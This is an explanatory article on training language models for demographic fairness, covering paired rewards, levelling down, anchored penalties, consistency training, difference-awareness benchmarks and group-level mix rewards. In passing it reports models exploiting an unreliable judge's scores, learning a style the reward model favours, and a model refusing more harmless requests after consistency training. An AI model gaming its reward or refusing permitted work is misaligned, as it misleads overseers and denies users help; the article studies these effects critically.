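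The attributes were also the easiest to handle. Training covered only Black and white, and female and male, and the prompts stated these explicitly. The swap function relies on each word having one opposite. Five racial groups would make ten pairs to compare, and many of the relevant words for attributes such as religion or disability have no obvious counterpart.

No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026, about two months after the paper came out. Demir and colleagues plan to release the counterfactual pairs but withhold the judges' rubrics and the division into folds, because they don't want to present their own view of which questions should be invariant as the correct one. Anyone repeating the open-ended evaluation will therefore have to write new instructions for the judges, and a different result could come from those instructions as easily as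 from the training.

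## Does closing the gap lower the quality of answers?

Reward Expectation Matching penalises the distance between two average scores. Training can shrink that distance by improving the answers in the worse arm or by degrading those in the better one, which is called levelling down. Any symmetric penalty (one that treats both arms alike) allows levelling down. In the savings example, the white user's answers average 5 and the Black user's average 3. The penalty falls to zero if both average 5, but also if both average 3 or 1. Only the ordinary reward for good answers favours the first result.

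### When the penalty outweighs the reward

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, work out when a symmetric penalty starts to make the better side worse. They study different versions of one request, not demographic pairs, but the algebra is the same. Write μ for the average reward in the better arm, μ′ for the average in the worse arm and λ for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

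J = ½ (μ + μ′) − (λ/4) (μ − μ′)².

The effect of a small rise in each average is

∂J/∂μ = ½ [1 − λ(μ − μ′)]

∂J/∂μ′ = ½ [1 + λ(μ − μ′)].

Raising the worse arm's average always improves the training objective, but raising the better arm's average improves it only while λ(μ − μ′) is below 1. In the savings example the gap is two points, so once λ exceeds 0.5, making the white user's answers worse improves the objective even if the Black user's answers don't get better. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimiser can find such a change whenever the model's parameters can affect the better arm's average without affecting the other arm's.

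The two derivatives always add up to 1, so a change that raises both averages equally still increases the reward, however strong the penalty is. This limits how much the penalty can lower quality. Two prompts that differ by one word draw on nearly all the same skills, so a symmetric penalty should rarely make a model worse at, say, explaining mortgages in general. The penalty is more likely to remove good material that only one arm has. For example, dropping the tip about an employer's matching contribution from the white user's savings answer closes that gap just as well as adding it to the Black user's.

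### Holding one side fixed

Wang and colleagues remove the incentive by choosing one version of the request as a trusted standard, which they call the anchor. The penalty treats the anchor's average as a constant. If μ now belongs to the anchor and μ′ to the other arm, the loss is

L = ½ (μ′ − sg[μ])²,

where sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the optimiser to ignore the fact that μ depends on the model. The gradient then has only one term:

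∇L = −(μ − μ′) ∇μ′

Nothing in it pushes on the anchor. Following the same steps as for Reward Expectation Matching gives the training rewards

Rᵢ = Aᵢ

R′ᵢ = A′ᵢ + α (r̄ − r̄′₋ᵢ)(r′ᵢ − r̄′₋ᵢ).

The anchor's answers keep their plain GRPO rewards, and the other arm gets the same correction as before. Suppose the white user's prompt is the anchor in the savings example:

| Answer | Plain GRPO | Symmetric correction | One-sided correction |
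|---|---|---|---|
| White user's worst | −1.34 | −0.14 | −1.34 |
| White user's best | +1.34 | +0.94 | +1.34 |
| Black user's worst | −1.41 | −1.77 | −1.77 |
| Black user's best | +1.41 | +2.13 | +2.13 |

The one-sided version keeps all the extra encouragement for the Black user's best answer and drops the discouragement for the white user's. The anchor can still change, because one model writes both sets of answers and an update for one prompt can affect what it writes for the other. The method can also still level down, because the correction changes sign when the other arm scores higher than the anchor, and training then lowers the higher score. Wang and colleagues want this because, in their setting, an unusually high score from an unreliable judge is a sign that the model is exploiting the judge. In a demographic pair, it could mean making one user's advice worse because it was better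 than the anchor's.

They compared the two penalties on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, using tasks that included moral reasoning and school mathematics. Each task came in several versions. A program could check the anchors, which included multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while a judge model scored most of the open-ended versions during training. The main measure is group accuracy, the share of tasks for which the model gets every version right. These are the results on test questions made in the same way as the training questions:

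| Training | Moral: every version right | Moral: average accuracy | Maths: every version right | Maths: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.31% | 75.39% | 64.60% | 93.81% |
| GRPO with symmetric penalty | 7.15% | 58.20% | 60.71% | 93.02% |
| GRPO with one-sided penalty | 59.85% | 85.51% | 63.72% | 93.64% |

On moral questions, the symmetric penalty lowered average accuracy by 17 points, so it did not make the model more consistent while preserving quality. The pattern was the same with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Group accuracy on moral questions was 40.15% without a penalty, 10.80% with the symmetric penalty and 65.69% with the one-sided one. The symmetric penalty did little harm in mathematics. Wang and colleagues say this is because a program can check most mathematical answers in any format, so no version's score is much less reliable than the others'.

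These figures are consistent with levelling down, but they pool the anchors with the open-ended versions, so they don't show which side got worse. A penalty that was too strong might also have disrupted training in other ways. A demographic pair is probably closer to the mathematics case, because both of its arms use the same format and the same reward model. The 27-point fall on moral questions is therefore a poor guide to how much the Meta methods would lower answer quality.

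### Is a smaller gap worth having if nobody gains?

Philosophers debated levelling down long before anyone applied the idea to software. Derek Parfit gave the objection its best-known form in *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level must be an improvement in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Many people find that absurd. Parfit set out an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On that view, a loss that helps nobody is not better in any respect. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, accepts that levelling down can be better in one respect but argues that it can still be much worse overall.

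Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply the argument to algorithms in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They object that fairness methods often meet their targets by lowering performance for the group the system served best, and they want developers to raise the worse-served groups to a minimum standard instead.

Unlike loans from a fixed budget, good advice can be given to one user without leaving less for another. If a model tells a white user but not a Black user about an employer's matching contribution, there is little reason to close the gap by withholding the tip from both. Some reductions in reward are harmless, though. A woman asking about mortgages loses little if the model drops its "Considerations for women", and she may reasonably prefer not to be addressed as a representative of her sex. A minimum standard would avoid making answers worse for one group just to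 match another, but it requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the prompt offset makes difficult.

### The same prompt without the attribute

A one-sided penalty requires a trusted side, and a demographic pair has no obvious one. A developer would need a reason to make the white user's answers the standard for everyone. Choosing whichever arm scores higher is unreliable because of the prompt offset. Even if both arms' answers are scored under the same prompt, each set may score higher under its own prompt, which leaves no better arm to copy. Several researchers have instead used a third prompt with the same request but without the irrelevant information.

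Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, call this consistency training. In their work on sycophancy, the irrelevant information is a remark by the user that favours a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The model first answers the question without the remark. Fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer when the remark is present, by minimising

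L = −E[ log π(y_clean | x_cue) ].

Here x_cue is the prompt with the remark and y_clean is the model's answer without it. The target, y_clean, is fixed before training starts, so training can't narrow the gap by making it worse. A second version of the method matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words.

Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally. With the activation version, Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's wrong suggestion 64% of the time, up from 49%. Matching the words did not reduce general knowledge, and two larger Gemma models scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But in a separate safety experiment, matching the words made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse substantially more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests would fix this. They did not test demographic cues.

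Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, did. Before training, one of their four models, Llama 3-OpenBioLLM, was sensitive to patients' race and gender when deciding on advanced medical imaging. Its probabilities differed by more than 15 percentage points between demographic groups in six of ten cases, and by 35 points in the worst one. They tried to remove such differences in four steps:

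1. A teacher model, Gemini, answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's demographics.
2. The researchers add a race, ethnicity or gender, chosen at random from a list.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
4. A program turns the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and marks the one closer to Gemini's answer as preferred.

About 1,500 questions went through these steps, and preference training on the results reduced the gaps for every model and task. Accuracy on 500 biomedical research questions did not fall much.

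The measure of success still allows levelling down. For decisions about pain relief, Poulain and colleagues report the largest difference between any two demographic groups in the probability of refusing treatment. A model that refused the opioid hydrocodone to every patient would have a difference of zero, and questions about research abstracts would not reveal the change. Poulain and colleagues appeal to minimax fairness, the principle of making outcomes for the worst-served group as good as possible, but the gap between groups doesn't measure how well any group is served.

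Nam and Demszky (2026) found an extreme form of this failure in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*. They asked models to rate teachers from classroom transcripts, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. An irrelevant statement about the teacher's background moved the average rating by up to 1.48 points. Describing the teacher as a white woman rather than a Black man usually lowered the rating, by 0.63 points in one small Llama model.

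Their remedy has the model write its reasoning twice, once with the statement in the prompt and once without. DPO then trains it to prefer the reasoning written without the statement, even when the statement is in the prompt. On its own, this training often produced a model that gave every transcript the same rating. Those ratings don't depend on the teacher's background, but they are useless. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how likely the preferred text is relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely while a third response becomes more likely.

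Nam and Demszky prevented the collapse by also training on experts' ratings of the same transcripts. Averaged over four small models, sensitivity to the irrelevant statements fell by 84%, and the rank correlation with the experts' ratings rose by 52%. The small Llama models started with correlations mostly indistinguishable from zero, so a large percentage gain doesn't necessarily make them very accurate raters. The method still improved both fairness and accuracy, but it relied on having an expert rating for every transcript, and nobody has comparable reference answers for savings advice.

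### Is the unmarked answer neutral?

All three methods treat the answer to the unmarked prompt as right for everyone. Irpan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and in their safety experiment they kept only prompts on which the model already behaved well. This filtering works when good behaviour means refusing a request, but it is much harder when good behaviour means giving sound financial advice without hidden assumptions. Demir and colleagues make the same objection, and add that a clean prompt may not exist and that close matching, like Response Matching, has trouble with harmless pronouns.

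A model may also fill in details that the prompt leaves out, as OLMo 3 7B did when it increasingly assumed that a worker of unstated gender was a woman. An answer to an unmarked prompt can therefore be an answer for a particular kind of person. If the answer to the unmarked savings prompt assumes someone with a salaried job and a workplace pension, consistency training will teach the model to give that answer to everybody.

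Poulain and colleagues used each model as its own teacher, and the gaps shrank only slightly less than with Gemini, even though the models were biased. This result seems to address this worry, but the gaps would shrink even if the unmarked answers were biased, because training moves all demographic groups towards the same answer. Comparing the unmarked answers with those in each arm before training would be more useful. If the unmarked answers are much closer to those for the white user than to those for the Black user, the unmarked prompt is not a neutral standard. This comparison would still miss a fault common to all three sets of answers.

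### Stronger corrections in the Meta experiment

Demir and colleagues used neither an unmarked prompt nor an anchor. Both their expectation-matching methods are symmetric, so the strength of the correction, α, determines how much levelling down can occur. They tried α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with the transformed method, and larger values gave a smaller gap on DiscrimEval. But at 0.2, the reward, the judge score and the accuracy on Difference Awareness questions that call for equal treatment all fell. At 0.1, the value they chose, the reward stayed close to plain GRPO's.

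Two of the three fairness measures got worse along with the reward, so this isn't a simple trade of quality for fairness. Those two count as fairness measures because the judges scored how evenly the model treated people, not how helpful it was. The third, DiscrimEval, may have improved because the model became less decisive rather than fairer. In the earlier example, odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 gave a gap of 0.81. If the model becomes less sure of everything and the odds drop to 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, the gap halves to 0.41 and the score improves.

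Levelling down could explain part of the fall in reward. Plain GRPO multiplies each score's distance from the group mean by 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. If one arm's answers are better under both prompts, the correction subtracts roughly 2α times the gap times that distance. With 16 answers per arm, training begins to favour the better arm's weaker answers once the gap times s exceeds about 4.7 at α = 0.1, or about 2.3 at α = 0.2. In the savings example, the gap is 2 and s is 2.24, so their product is about 4.5. This is just below the threshold at α = 0.1, so the model would still learn, though only barely, to prefer the white user's better answers, but at α = 0.2 it would learn to prefer the worse ones.

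That calculation doesn't apply to every pair. When each arm's answers score higher under their own prompt by the same amount, the two parts of the correction cancel for any quality that both prompts reward equally, so the correction acts only on the tailoring. In the final Meta models, each demographic group's answers scored higher on average under that group's own prompt, so levelling down may have been limited to a minority of pairs. Noise is another possible cause. A larger α multiplies the sampling error in the estimated gaps as well as the gaps themselves, and noisier updates could slow all of the model's learning.

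A penalty aimed at one attribute may also cause harm elsewhere. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, then tested nine attributes on the BBQ benchmark. Overall results improved, but separating them by question type showed that training against one bias can noticeably worsen others.

### How the Meta study measured quality

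Demir and colleagues conclude that their methods keep most of the helpfulness that reinforcement learning adds. Their main evidence comes from 725 prompts that mention no person, such as "What is 5G?". Each trained model answered the prompts held out from its training, and the Skywork reward model scored the answers. All five conditions scored similarly.

Skywork also supplied the reward in training, so its scores are weak evidence of answer quality. Holding out the test prompts rules out memorised answers, but the model could still have learned a style that Skywork scores highly, even on new prompts. The prompts also don't vary the user's demographic group, so a model could give worse savings advice to white users without affecting this measure. The judges' four criteria for the counterfactual pairs include neither accuracy nor usefulness.

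The sample answers give some reason for concern. Of the twelve printed in full, eleven include a good-luck wish near the end, whether the question is about mortgages, a job description or theme-park rides. Several attribute precise claims to a well-known source without giving a title or link. One cites NerdWallet for the finding that savings success is "75% related to habits, knowledge, and discipline". Another cites McKinsey for the claim that a good male change-management executive makes success 60–80% more likely. The paper doesn't give the reward for each sample, so readers can't tell whether such claims raised the score, but training on that reward evidently did not remove them.

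Even a pair with a fairly high judge score can contain basic errors. Under Reward Symmetrization, the boy's Disneyland answer describes "It's a Small World" as a walk-through and the girl's describes it as a carousel, but it is a boat ride. The pair still scored 71.88 out of 100 because the judges were scoring equal treatment.

A lower reward would not prove that answers had got worse, either. Part of Skywork's score is the own-prompt bonus for tailored answers, which a method that removes tailoring should lose. To detect levelling down, researchers could have people, or a judge model unrelated to the training reward, compare each method's answers with plain GRPO's answers to the same prompt. They would also need to check the facts in the answers and report each arm separately. If the white user's answers lost more of these comparisons than before while the Black user's won no more, the gap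 would have closed by levelling down.

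## Can a model ignore a demographic attribute where it is irrelevant and use it where it matters?

Someone who asks for notable female filmmakers should get a different list from someone who asks for notable male ones. A paired reward for these two prompts could make the answers worse. Suppose a list of women directors scores 12 under the female prompt. The swap function changes "female directors" to "male directors" but leaves the names alone, and the result scores 2 under the male prompt. Reward Symmetrization averages the two scores to 7. A vague reply that suggests browsing a film archive might score 8 under both prompts, so GRPO would favour the vague reply. Developers therefore have to decide which pairs the reward should cover. The trained model then has to work out whether the attribute matters in each prompt, because users don't label their prompts.

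### Two views of fair treatment

On one view, a model should treat demographic groups identically unless it has a compelling reason not to. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this principle formal equality and say it guards against arbitrary discrimination. The principle also limits the damage from a model's false beliefs, since a model that never acts on a user's gender can't act on a mistaken idea about women.

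Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on this default, partly because it is easy to test by changing one word. Some correct answers depend on the group. The United States military draft applies to men but not women, and calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists. In January 2025, the team asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. It suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed, none of whom is Chinese.

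Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that differentiating between groups in the wrong situation is discrimination, and that it can make group differences look natural and fixed. The two views therefore overlap in many cases, and the hard part is deciding when treating groups differently is justified.

### A benchmark for justified differences

To measure this ability, Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on a value judgement. One normative set asks whether employers hiring for a given job should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither. The expected answer is Black Americans for management analysts, a job in which they are underrepresented, and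 neither group for travel clerks.

Half the questions in each set require the model to pick out one group, and half require it to treat both alike. The letters below stand for the number of answers of each kind:

| | Model picks group 1 | Model picks group 2 | Model treats both alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is correct | A | B | C |
| Equal treatment is correct | D | E | F |

The benchmark has two measures:

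DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of difference-required questions the model gets right. CtxtAware falls when the model also chooses a group when it should treat groups equally. A model that chose the correct group in all 1,000 difference-required questions but also chose a group in all 1,000 equal-treatment questions would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

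Demir and colleagues report accuracy on the equal-treatment questions, F / (D + E + F), and describe it as corresponding to CtxtAware. The two measures can differ considerably. If two models each wrongly choose a group in 400 of the 1,000 equal-treatment questions, both are 60% accurate. But if one gets 900 difference-required questions right and the other only 300, their CtxtAware scores are 0.69 and 0.43.

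Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on BBQ and DiscrimEval, but rarely above 0.75 on the new DiffAware and CtxtAware measures. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Prompts that told models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, even on factual questions. With these prompts, some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

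Prompts can still push recent models toward ignoring group membership or toward using it where it is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna chose the expected group in 76.8% of the affirmative-action questions that required different treatment. When they told it to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, the figure fell to 4.8%. Having the model decide whether group membership was relevant before answering raised the figure to 89.7%, but the published totals imply that accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell from about 44% to 14%. The model had judged group membership relevant in 96.7% of all the questions, although only half called for different treatment.

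When the researchers supplied the correct judgement instead, overall accuracy on this set rose from 52% to 86%, so the model could apparently act on the judgement when given it. But correct judgements made little difference on two of the other three sets, which means that recognising the right cases is not the only difficulty.

Training can help a model recognise whether a demographic attribute is relevant. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to classify whether a question requires recognising group differences. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6% on equal-treatment questions and stayed at about 65% on difference-required questions. Part of the gain came from formatting, because the researchers could not extract a verdict from 27% of the original model's outputs and counted these as errors.

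The explanations got worse as the verdicts improved, a problem that multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed. In one example, the original model wrongly rejects a Catholic diocese's preference for Catholic candidates as directors of religious education. The trained model accepts the preference, but its explanation is that Catholics have superior moral understanding. After the first stage of training, 435 of 1,624 explanations were more harmful than the original model's. A repair stage cut this to 119, but the researchers drew the repair examples from the same test prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

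### How the Meta study labelled its pairs

Demir and colleagues needed a label for each pair before they could decide which reward to use. Their policy makes a pair dependent if the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, which can happen in four ways:

- one version of the prompt is factually impossible;
- the answer has to list different people, as with notable female and male filmmakers;
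- the attribute changes an assessment of health or risk;
- the request concerns a resource that differs between groups.

None of these applies to the earlier examples of cooking instructions (invariant) and advice before a blind date (agnostic).

The policy favours equal treatment. Positively framed requests are labelled invariant by default, and to label a pair dependent, the labeller must cite the specific content that should differ. Under these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled only 379 of the 2,582 pairs dependent and 466 agnostic. Even among the health questions, 77% were invariant. Of the dependent pairs, 82 came from Wikidata entries about people, where the need for different answers is usually obvious.

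### Training on both kinds of pair

In a separate experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mention no person, all in the same runs. They applied a paired reward only to the invariant pairs:

- for an invariant pair, the reward was that of Reward Symmetrization or Transformed Reward Expectation Matching;
- for every other prompt, it was the ordinary standardised GRPO reward.

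Dependent pairs received no paired reward because there is no single correct way for two answers to differ. A third run used plain GRPO throughout. The language model never saw the labels, so it had to infer from each prompt whether the attribute mattered.

Judges scored the dependent answers on whether they used the attribute judiciously, had an appropriate tone, and made real use of the attribute. Repeating the attribute or changing a pronoun didn't count as real use. To give more than half marks for real use, a judge had to name a claim or recommendation that made the answer better than one that ignored the attribute.

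| | Plain GRPO | Reward Symmetrization | Transformed Reward Expectation Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score on dependent pairs | Fell | Stayed near the start | Stayed near the start |
| Accuracy, difference required | Rose | Rose | Below the other two |
| Accuracy, equal treatment required | Fell | Fell | Kept its early level |
| DiscrimEval gap | Grew | Grew to the same level | Grew to the same level |

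Both paired methods also beat plain GRPO on three of the four criteria for invariant pairs. Every method scored close to the maximum on the fourth, which was whether the answer assumed equal ability.

### Did the model learn the boundary?

Demir and colleagues conclude that the model appears to learn the boundary between invariant and dependent prompts, but the benchmark results give little support for this. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching did better than plain GRPO where equal treatment was correct and worse where a difference was correct. A model could produce this pattern just by choosing a group less often.

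Suppose a model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of question and chooses a group 70% of the time on both. If every group it chooses on difference-required questions is correct, its accuracy is 70% on those questions and 30% on equal-treatment questions. If training makes it choose a group only 50% of the time, both accuracies become 50%. The model then looks fairer on equal-treatment questions and less aware on difference-required questions, but it is no better at distinguishing between them. With equal numbers of each kind, CtxtAware would be 0.5 before and after training. Computing CtxtAware from the Meta models' answers would therefore be a better test of the claim.

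Reward Symmetrization gives even less support, because its accuracy moved in the same direction as plain GRPO's on each kind of question. All three methods also ended with the same DiscrimEval gap, so the paired rewards lost the advantage on yes-or-no decisions that they had when training used only invariant pairs.

The correction may not directly cause the lower accuracy on difference-required questions, though. Of the three strengths the researchers tried, the weakest (α = 0.05) gave the lowest accuracy. If the correction were suppressing justified differences, the weakest version should have reduced accuracy the least. Chance variation between runs could explain some of the shortfall.

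The questions are also an imperfect test. Demir and colleagues used 1,819 questions, 848 of them from the affirmative-action set. Wang, Phan and colleagues built that set so that the difference-required questions concern jobs paying more than 1.25 times the median wage, and the equal-treatment questions concern jobs paying less than 0.85 times the median. A model could answer all the questions in that set correctly without information about who was underrepresented, by naming the disadvantaged group for every well-paid job and neither group for every badly paid one.

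The judge scores are more encouraging, but they mostly concern how the model used the attribute. Plain GRPO lost points for poor judgement and inappropriate tone. It scored about the same as the paired methods for using the attribute, and all three scored above the starting model. The paired rewards seem to have made answers less stereotyped without stopping the model from using relevant information. On agnostic pairs, both paired methods beat plain GRPO whether judges applied the criteria for invariant or for dependent pairs. Both sets of criteria penalise stereotypes and stereotyped tone, so a model that stereotypes less in general could do better on both without being able to tell when the attribute is relevant.

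Demir and colleagues trained some models only on invariant pairs and tested them only on such pairs, so it is unknown whether those models also preserved their answers on dependent pairs. If they did, the benefit would not come from mixing the two kinds of pair in training. A further run that applied the paired reward to every pair, including the dependent ones, would show how much damage the labels prevent.

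### Who decides when an attribute matters?

Even a model that reproduced every label would have learned only one policy's boundary. Demir and colleagues withhold their rubrics for this reason and describe their contribution as the division into three classes, not the choice of what belongs in each.

That is a reasonable position for researchers, but a developer who trains a model this way has to choose. Every pair labelled invariant pushes the model towards equal answers, whether or not anyone publishes the reasons. Withholding the full rubrics also makes it harder for outsiders to find judgements they would dispute. Wang, Phan and colleagues instead name the value behind each normative set. For affirmative action, the value is that employers need such measures to correct for past discrimination. They add that people who reject this value can still use the questions to learn how a model behaves.

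In medicine, the dispute can be about evidence as well as values. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with facts such as age and sex, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* recounts that the first widely used equation, published in 1999, also included race, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. The paper calls this a misconception that led doctors to overestimate Black patients' kidney function for decades. An overestimate can make a patient look too healthy for a transplant. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) explains that a 2021 consensus statement recommended equations without race because race is a social category and not a biological variable.

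A Black man and a white man each give a model the same creatinine level and ask how well their kidneys are working. In 2020, the standard equation gave them different results, so the pair of prompts would have been dependent under the Meta policy. The current equation gives them the same result, so the pair is now invariant. A pair of prompts from a woman and a man would still be dependent, because the equation includes sex.

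The evidence on removing race from kidney function equations is mixed. A study of adults in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, found that the race-free equation identified more kidney disease among people of African descent. It did not improve diagnostic accuracy or the prediction of cardiovascular risk in the study population overall.

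A lower estimate can harm cancer patients, because doctors use it to set chemotherapy doses and decide who can join a trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten drugs. Without the race term, the number of patients who would be ineligible or need a dose adjustment rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The simulation deleted race from the 2009 equation rather than using the 2021 replacement, so these figures may not apply to current practice. Still, removing race could help one Black patient get a transplant and lead to another getting too little chemotherapy.

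Lung function raises a similar problem. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, European and American respiratory societies endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023, and researchers estimate that these improve early diagnosis in Black people. The review also reports warnings that removing race from clinical algorithms could widen disparities if race is a strong predictor.

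The agnostic label doesn't fit such cases well. Two kinds of advice before a blind date can both be good, but a chemotherapy dose may be too low or too high, and experts can disagree about which. A model could give both patients the current estimate and explain that older equations gave Black patients a higher one, which may matter for dosing. The two answers would be the same even though both discuss race. However, a judge applying the Meta study's criteria for invariant pairs might mark that explanation down as unrequested commentary.

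## How do rewards computed over whole groups work?

A paired reward needs two versions of a prompt that mention different people, but many prompts don't mention anyone's race or gender. Suppose a teacher asks a model for an arithmetic problem about a nurse. The prompt has no gender to swap, and a single problem about a female nurse is fine. But if the model writes about a woman every time, it repeats a stereotype that only shows up across many answers. To correct this, a reward has to depend on a whole set of answers. Researchers have used group-level rewards to balance the people who appear in a model's outputs, to even out the accuracy of diagnoses across patient groups, and to share benefits more equally in simulations.

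### Matching the mix of outputs

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, sort answers into categories and reward the categories that appear too rarely. All eight authors of the counterfactual-invariance study are on this Meta team. Let P(z) be the probability that an answer to prompt x falls into category z, and let P*(z) be the share the developer wants. The simplest loss is the squared error:

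L = ½ Σ ( P(z) − P*(z) )²

Its gradient is

∇L = Σ ( P(z) − P*(z) ) ∇P(z).

P(z) is the total probability of all answers in category z, so the score-function identity gives

∇P(z) = E[ 1{y is in z} ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where 1{y is in z} equals 1 if answer y belongs to the category and 0 otherwise. Each answer belongs to one category, so substituting this into ∇L leaves one term per answer. With z now standing for the category of answer y,

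−∇L = E[ ( P*(z) − P(z) ) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

This is an ordinary policy gradient in which the reward for an answer in category z is P*(z) − P(z), the category's target share minus its actual share. During training, P(z) is estimated as the category's share of the sampled answers.

Suppose the teacher's target is for half the nurses to be men, and 12 of 16 sampled answers are about women. Each answer about a woman gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and each answer about a man gets 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. GRPO then standardises these rewards to −0.58 and +1.73.

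The same derivation works for other measures of distance between the two distributions. Forward KL is KL(P* ‖ P) and reverse KL is KL(P ‖ P*). In the Jensen-Shannon version, M is again the midpoint, ½(P* + P). The table gives the reward for an answer about a woman, then for one about a man.

| Distance | Reward | 12 women, 4 men | 15 women, 1 man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | P* − P | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.44, +0.44 |
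| Forward KL | P*/P − 1 | −0.33, +1.00 | −0.47, +7.00 |
| Reverse KL | log P* − log P | −0.41, +0.69 | −0.63, +2.08 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ (log M − log P) | −0.09, +0.20 | −0.13, +0.75 |

With only two categories and no other reward, the choice of formula makes no difference. All four give a higher reward to answers about men, and standardisation removes the size of the difference. Standardisation also keeps updates from shrinking near the target, so a 9–7 split produces an update about as strong as a 12–4 split. A model that is exactly on target will produce an 8–8 split only about 20% of the time. The rest of the time, the reward corrects an imbalance that arose by chance.

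The formulas matter when there are more categories or a second reward. Kulkarni and colleagues add a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

R = α · R_correct + (1 − α) · R_mix

When α = 0.8 and a group contains 15 problems about women and one about a man, forward KL can reward an incorrect problem more than a correct one. If the problem about the man is incorrect, it still earns a reward of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, while a correct problem about a woman earns 0.71, so training would favour the incorrect problem. With squared error, the incorrect problem earns only 0.09. Multiplying the two parts of the reward instead, R = R_correct · (1 + λ R_mix), ensures that incorrect problems always earn zero.

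Kulkarni and colleagues name fairness as a use for the method, but they tested it on languages. A four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved mathematics problems in five human languages and wrote programs in five programming languages. The researchers set two targets, one with equal shares of all five languages and one with a third each of three languages and none of the other two (English and Chinese for mathematics, Python and C++ for programming). When they rewarded only correctness, the model concentrated on one language, which was Chinese for school mathematics, Spanish for competition mathematics and Python for programming. With the mix reward, every run that aimed for equal shares came closer to them than the best correctness-only run.

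This lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training for correctness alone. On school mathematics, typical accuracy was 80.2% to 84.0%, depending on the formula and target, compared with 86.7% when training for correctness alone. Some of the loss probably occurred because the model solves problems better in some languages than in others. A demographic target might reduce accuracy less, since a fictional nurse's gender shouldn't affect the arithmetic.

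Reverse KL matched the target best in five of six combinations of task and target, and squared error was worst in four. In a separate experiment with no correctness reward, forward KL did best. No formula can bring back a category that has disappeared, because if all 16 answers in a group are about women, they all earn the same mix reward, which gives GRPO no basis for favoring any of them. So the researchers fine-tuned the model to use all five languages before training with the mix reward, but some runs still reduced one of the target languages to less than 2% of answers.

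For demographic categories, it also matters which answers are counted together. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a variant that pools the counts over several prompts. If half the prompts were about nurses and half about engineers, a model could write only about female nurses and male engineers and still meet a pooled 50/50 target. Counting separately for each prompt prevents this, but the reward still only balances how often men and women appear. A model could put every male nurse in charge of a ward and make every female nurse his assistant without lowering its reward.

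A developer could also apply the mix reward to counterfactual pairs, for example by sorting answers about savings by whether they mention an employer's matching contribution and using each arm's share as the other arm's target. If 90% of the white user's answers mention it and 70% of the Black user's do, a mention receives a reward of −0.2 in the first arm and +0.2 in the second. This reward would compare the advice itself, whereas expectation matching compares only average scores. But someone would have to list the important kinds of advice in advance, and the model could still close the gap by dropping the tip from both arms. Neither Meta paper reports a test of this approach.

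### Demographic targets in images and text

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, used a similar reward on demographic attributes, though in image generators. Classifiers label the apparent gender, age and race of the person in each of N images for a prompt. If N_k images fall into category k, each of them earns

r = log( (N − N_k) / N_k ),

ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero. For 12 women and 4 men, the rewards are −1.10 and +1.10. For attributes with more than two categories, the researchers subtract the average reward over categories, so that a perfectly even mix earns zero.

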